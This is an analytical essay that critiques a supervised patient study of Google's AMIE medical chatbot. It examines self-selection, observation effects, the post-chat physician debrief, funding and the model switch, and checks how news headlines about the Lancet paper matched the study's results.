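The reactions to AMIE are probably somewhat too favorable. The patients were volunteers with computers at home, they knew a physician was watching, and they talked with that physician before they rated the chat. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, but not the effect of talking with the physician. The reports that followed the Lancet paper in October 2026 mostly gave its numbers correctly, but some headlines made claims the study had not tested.

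### Who took part

Brodeur and colleagues report that enrollment was about 10% of the practice's urgent care visits during the study. That matches the 140 patients who agreed by phone, but the 98 patients in the analysis make up just under 7%. Most of the remaining 93% did not refuse, since many were ineligible. Still, those who took part had agreed to spend extra time with a chatbot and were presumably more open to the idea than those who declined, which would raise the ratings.

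Brodeur and colleagues take it as a sign that the results generalize that participants largely resembled the clinic's other urgent care patients, apart from their age. This is weak reassurance, because patients of the same age, sex and ethnicity can feel very differently about chatbots, and those who like them may be more likely to take part. The researchers also say that the study may have attracted patients who were highly engaged in their care, but they mention this only when discussing how few participants missed their appointments.

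Self-selection is less of a problem for the finding that attitudes towards AI improved, because the researchers compared patients' answers with their own earlier ones. Enthusiasts who start near the top of the scale have little room to move up, so self-selection may have made the improvement look smaller. But we can't tell whether the skeptics who stayed away would have changed their minds too.

The PCPs were volunteers as well. At Healthcare Associates, 11 of the 56 attending physicians (20%) and 61 of the 110 residents (55%) joined the study. Only PCPs who routinely saw urgent care patients could join, so some of the other attendings may not have qualified. But the 11 who joined were due to see 62 of the 100 patients, so if they were the attendings most interested in AI, the PCPs' ratings are too high. Some of the PCPs' colleagues also helped run the study, and the PCPs couldn't answer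 anonymously because the survey form asked for the patient's record number. Brodeur and colleagues do not discuss either problem.

Participants had to use the practice's online portal and own a computer, and 46% gave themselves the highest possible scores for skill with technology. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the computer requirement often kept people out and probably made the sample younger. But the effect on the ratings may be modest. For example, if 80% of patients under 60 and 60% of older patients liked the chat, 75% of participants would like it in a sample where a quarter were over 60. With equal numbers from both age groups, which is closer to the clinic's usual mix, 70% would.

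The ratings also leave out some of the patients most likely to complain. Of the 114 who began a chat, 12 dropped out because of technical problems or protocol deviations. Brodeur and colleagues consider the 88% completion rate high, but they concede that the study probably understates how many patients would struggle with the technology.

However, the setup could also have lowered the ratings. Patients who spent ten minutes on passwords and screen sharing may have been in a worse mood when AMIE asked its first question. A patient using AMIE on a phone in routine care would not have that problem.

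### Payment and observation

The researchers paid patients $25 for the chat and raised this to $50 midway through the study. Patients may feel a little friendlier towards a project that pays them, but payment also attracts people with no particular interest in AI, which offsets some of the self-selection. Patients received the money whatever they thought of AMIE, so it probably had little effect on their ratings. Brodeur and colleagues do not discuss this effect.

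The researchers accept that the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently when they know they are being observed, may have inflated the survey ratings and made interview comments more favorable. A patient who knows that a physician from the project has followed every message may find it awkward to call the conversation poor. It would help to know whether the video call had ended when patients filled in the survey, but the preprint does not report this.

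Brodeur and colleagues think observation probably also discouraged patients from challenging AMIE, for instance with something they had read online about their condition. Earlier research has found that such input can make a language model's answers less safe. A patient alone at home, convinced by a website that she has Lyme disease, might argue with AMIE for much longer than anyone did in Boston, and it is unclear how safe AMIE's answers would be then.

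Observation may have had the opposite effect on answers to the questions about trust. Patients knew that a physician they had never met was reading the conversation, which is a fairly good reason not to agree that a chatbot keeps information confidential. Some might have rated AMIE's confidentiality higher if they had used it alone, even though a company could still have stored everything they wrote.

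### The debrief

The conversation with the supervisor is the hardest problem to dismiss, because patients rated how well AMIE had explained things and put them at ease only after that conversation. Supervisors had instructions to address the patient's concerns, clarify information and correct any errors they had noticed.

Suppose a patient with headaches sees a brain tumor on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses and is frightened. In the debrief, the supervisor explains that the tumor is listed because it would be serious, not because it is likely, and she calms down. She then gives AMIE a high rating for explaining her condition, although the supervisor had explained it. Without the debrief, she might have given AMIE a low rating.

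Supervisors' corrections can't account for much of the favorable ratings. According to coverage of the Lancet paper, supervisors corrected or added to at most six chats. If all six patients returned the survey and would otherwise have rated AMIE badly, the favorable share among the 89 who returned it would fall by about seven percentage points. A correction could even have lowered a rating by drawing attention to a mistake the patient had missed. Reassurance during the debrief is a bigger concern because every patient had one.

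The same doubt applies to patients' attitudes towards AI, which improved between the survey before the chat and the one after the debrief. Some of that improvement may have come from learning that a physician had checked the conversation and found nothing wrong. If so, patients became more positive about supervised AI, and their answers are weaker evidence of how they feel about a chatbot on its own.

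Brodeur and colleagues disclose the order of events but do not list it among the study's limitations. They present the supervision as a strength and call it a possible "gold standard" for overseeing what a language model tells patients. The supervision was a sensible safety measure, because letting someone leave the call with a false belief about their health would have been wrong.

The researchers could have kept the debrief and still measured its effect. For example, they could have randomly assigned half the patients to answer five or six rating questions before speaking with the supervisor, and the other half afterwards. The first group would have received corrections a few minutes later, but the supervisor could still have stopped any chat that looked dangerous.

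### Why a comparison group would help

With a comparison group, researchers could have separated AMIE's effect from most of these influences. Suppose a second group of volunteers had filled in an ordinary symptom questionnaire, for the same payment, with the same physician watching and the same debrief. If 80% of patients rated AMIE favorably and 70% rated the questionnaire favorably, most of AMIE's score would have little to do with AMIE. Brodeur and colleagues list the single-arm design as a limitation but consider 100 patients enough to assess safety and feasibility. That is reasonable for feasibility, but the ratings would have the same biases in a larger study with the same design.

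### Funding and the change of model

Thirty-one of the preprint's 47 authors list Google Research or Google DeepMind as their affiliation. According to the preprint's disclosures, these employees may own stock in Alphabet, which funded the study.

Funding may have affected which results the researchers emphasized, though it could not change patients' survey answers. The preprint's abstract mentions high patient satisfaction and improved attitudes towards AI, but not that fewer than half of patients found AMIE honest or trusted it with their information. It says PCPs found the material useful, but does not mention the missing surveys. Patients' ratings of their visits do not appear anywhere in the preprint.

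On the other hand, Brodeur and colleagues disclosed unwelcome findings. They reported the low trust ratings in the main text and stated in the abstract that PCPs wrote more practical and cheaper management plans than AMIE. They had also registered their main outcomes in advance. Physicians from Beth Israel Deaconess supervised the chats and settled the final diagnoses, but the hospital's physicians were partners in the project, so they were not independent of it either.

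Other researchers would find it hard to repeat the study and check its results, because Google has not released AMIE's code or the instructions it gives the model. Google cites the risks of unsupervised medical use. Those risks are real, but Google could presumably give an outside research team supervised access.

The switch to a faster, lighter model after 50 chats probably matters less than the other problems. The combined ratings could understate what patients would think of a fast version if slow replies annoyed them, or overstate the lighter model's quality if it asked worse questions. Brodeur and colleagues report no test of either effect. Comparing the two halves of the study would not isolate the effect of the switch, because the researchers also raised the payments midway, which may have attracted slightly different volunteers.

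### What the headlines claimed

Google announced the Lancet publication on October 8, and other outlets reported it over the following weeks. Zazoom reposted *L’AI visita i pazienti prima del medico e lo aiuta nella diagnosi* (2026), roughly "AI sees patients before the doctor and helps with the diagnosis," from the website of the Italian newspaper Gazzetta. *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) is a short assessment by a physician who runs a health AI business. The table compares the main claims with the results behind them.

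| Source | Main claim in the headline | Result that supports it | Missing from the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaekermann, for Google | AI could improve patient-physician relationships | Interviews with ten PCPs and 20 patients | No comparison with ordinary visits |
| Live Well News | No safety stops | None in 100 completed chats | A physician watched every chat |
| Hits Radio | Chatbots could safely help diagnose patients | No safety stops; final diagnosis among AMIE's top three in 75% of cases | A physician watched every chat |
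| Zazoom | AI helps the doctor with the diagnosis | PCPs found the material helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits | No test of whether diagnoses improved |
| Campbell | AI gives patients time to talk | High ratings for listening and politeness | No measurement of how long visits lasted |
| Fraga | Trust is still a problem | Fewer than half of patients called AMIE honest or trusted it with their information | Few patients actively distrusted it |
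| Yesil | AMIE passed peer review "with limits" | PCPs' plans were cheaper and more practical | AMIE's plans were similar in safety |

A headline can't fit every caveat, and some of these articles supply the missing information further down. Live Well News mentions the live supervision, the corrections, the lack of a comparison group and the funding directly below its headline, so readers who stopped there would still have a fair idea of the study.

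### Google's claim about relationships

Google's full title was "Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships." The words "suggests" and "could" make the claim tentative, and the interviews with PCPs and patients partly support it.

However, this was not one of the study's main findings. Patients did rate how well AMIE fostered a relationship, but the question was about AMIE, not their physician. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues leave it to future research to find out how AI could be built into care so that it strengthens the relationship between patient and physician.

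Google's March post about the preprint was more modest. Its title included "exploring the feasibility", and it described how a physician oversaw the chats and was ready to intervene. Schaekermann, who wrote the October post, helped lead the study and knew its limits well. The October title somewhat overstates what this study found, though it would be a reasonable hypothesis for the next one.

### How safe is "no safety stops"?

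Live Well News and Hits Radio both led with safety, and the result behind their headlines is accurate. The count of zero chats stopped for safety leaves out the two patients whom the researchers excluded during the chat. Live Well News allows for this by saying that no chat ended "on preset safety grounds."

A hundred chats are too few to rule out a small risk. If 3% of chats needed a safety stop, a study of 100 chats would still have none about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). The true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean about 44 stops across the 1,452 urgent care visits that the practice scheduled during the study. Even this estimate assumes that the supervisors recognized every dangerous chat and that the other patients were like the volunteers.

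The researchers seem to have become more cautious in their claims about safety between the preprint and the Lancet paper. In the preprint's abstract, they write that the study demonstrates "initial feasibility, safety, and user acceptance." In the Lancet version, as quoted by Hits Radio, they claim only "initial feasibility" and mention safety as one of the things they used to assess it. They also stress that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management." Reviewers or editors may have asked for the change.

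Hits Radio includes that warning, the hallucination, and the conversation that a doctor rated "somewhat harmful". The article says that researchers in the US tested "an AI chatbot", but it never mentions Google, which developed the chatbot and paid for the study.

### Help for doctors, time to talk and trust

The evidence on diagnosis doesn't fully support the Italian headline. PCPs found the material helpful for preparing, but the researchers had no diagnoses that the same PCPs had made without AMIE's help. AMIE may well have improved some diagnoses and worsened others.

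Yesil rightly says that the study does not show that AMIE and physicians are equally good. The evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE's lists of diagnoses and the physicians' (p = 0.6), but 98 cases can easily be too few to detect a moderate difference. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference they would tolerate, and then show that the real one was smaller.

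Yesil is less accurate about what went wrong. He writes that supervisors frequently had to add information, but Hits Radio reports that this happened in five of 98 conversations. He also suggests that peer review toned down early claims of broad superiority, but those claims came from Google's simulations. The March preprint had already described AMIE and the PCPs as similar overall, with the PCPs ahead on cost and practicality.

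Yesil's subheading, that human doctors "still write better treatment plans", is only partly right, because the differences in safety (p = 1.0) and appropriateness (p = 0.1) were not significant. However, the researchers corrected for having asked five questions, which normally means multiplying each p-value by five. If the published value includes that correction, the uncorrected p-value for appropriateness was about 0.02, so there may be a real difference in appropriateness too.

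Campbell praises AMIE for letting patients talk without interruption, and patients did rate it highly for listening. He also says they never felt like a burden, but the closest finding in the preprint is that interviewees felt less intimidated and pressured than they often do in clinical settings. Campbell blames government rules for short appointments and uses the study to argue for changing them, but the study did not test whether longer appointments would please patients as much as AMIE did. His article does not mention that a physician watched every chat, which matters for his argument because patients had a physician's attention while they used the chatbot.

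Fraga's headline emphasizes the opposite side of the same survey and is equally accurate. Patients liked how AMIE listened, but many were unsure whether it would keep their information private. Campbell's article alone would probably lead readers to expect patients to welcome such a chatbot, while Fraga's headline alone might lead them to expect refusal. The survey supports neither prediction, because most of the patients who didn't express trust were neutral.

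Coverage was more cautious by November. Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) describes the usefulness and limits of medical AI under supervision, and adds that the study does not show that AMIE works autonomously. This is close to the researchers' position in the Lancet.

### What an outside expert made of it

Hits Radio asked Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, the professional body for family doctors in the UK, for her opinion. She welcomed research with real patients but noted that the study was small and came from a single American practice. Her main objection was that the study cannot show how safe or effective AMIE would be without a doctor's oversight, because a doctor supervised every conversation and spoke with the patient afterwards.

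The researchers largely agree with Tzortziou Brown. According to Hits Radio, they called for further studies of diagnostic safety, communication, doctors' workloads, cost and how much oversight a chatbot needs. She also wants researchers to study inequalities and whether patients' health improves. Inequalities are especially relevant because the Boston study excluded people without a computer and those whose primary language was not English. She also called for regulation and clear accountability before the National Health Service introduces such tools.

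She added that GPs diagnose partly from what they have learned about a patient over the years, and that AI should support the relationship between GP and patient. This is a good argument against replacing GPs, but a weaker one against the Boston clinic's use of AMIE, because patients with prompt appointments might see a PCP who did not know them. Like Google, the Royal College also has an interest in the outcome, because chatbots could change the work of the profession it represents.

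Tzortziou Brown and the researchers differ most clearly on who should do the next studies. She asked for independent studies, but the researchers' recommendations, as Hits Radio reported them, did not include this. Google's planned randomized study with Included Health would provide the comparison with current care that she wants, but Google would again be helping to test its own product.
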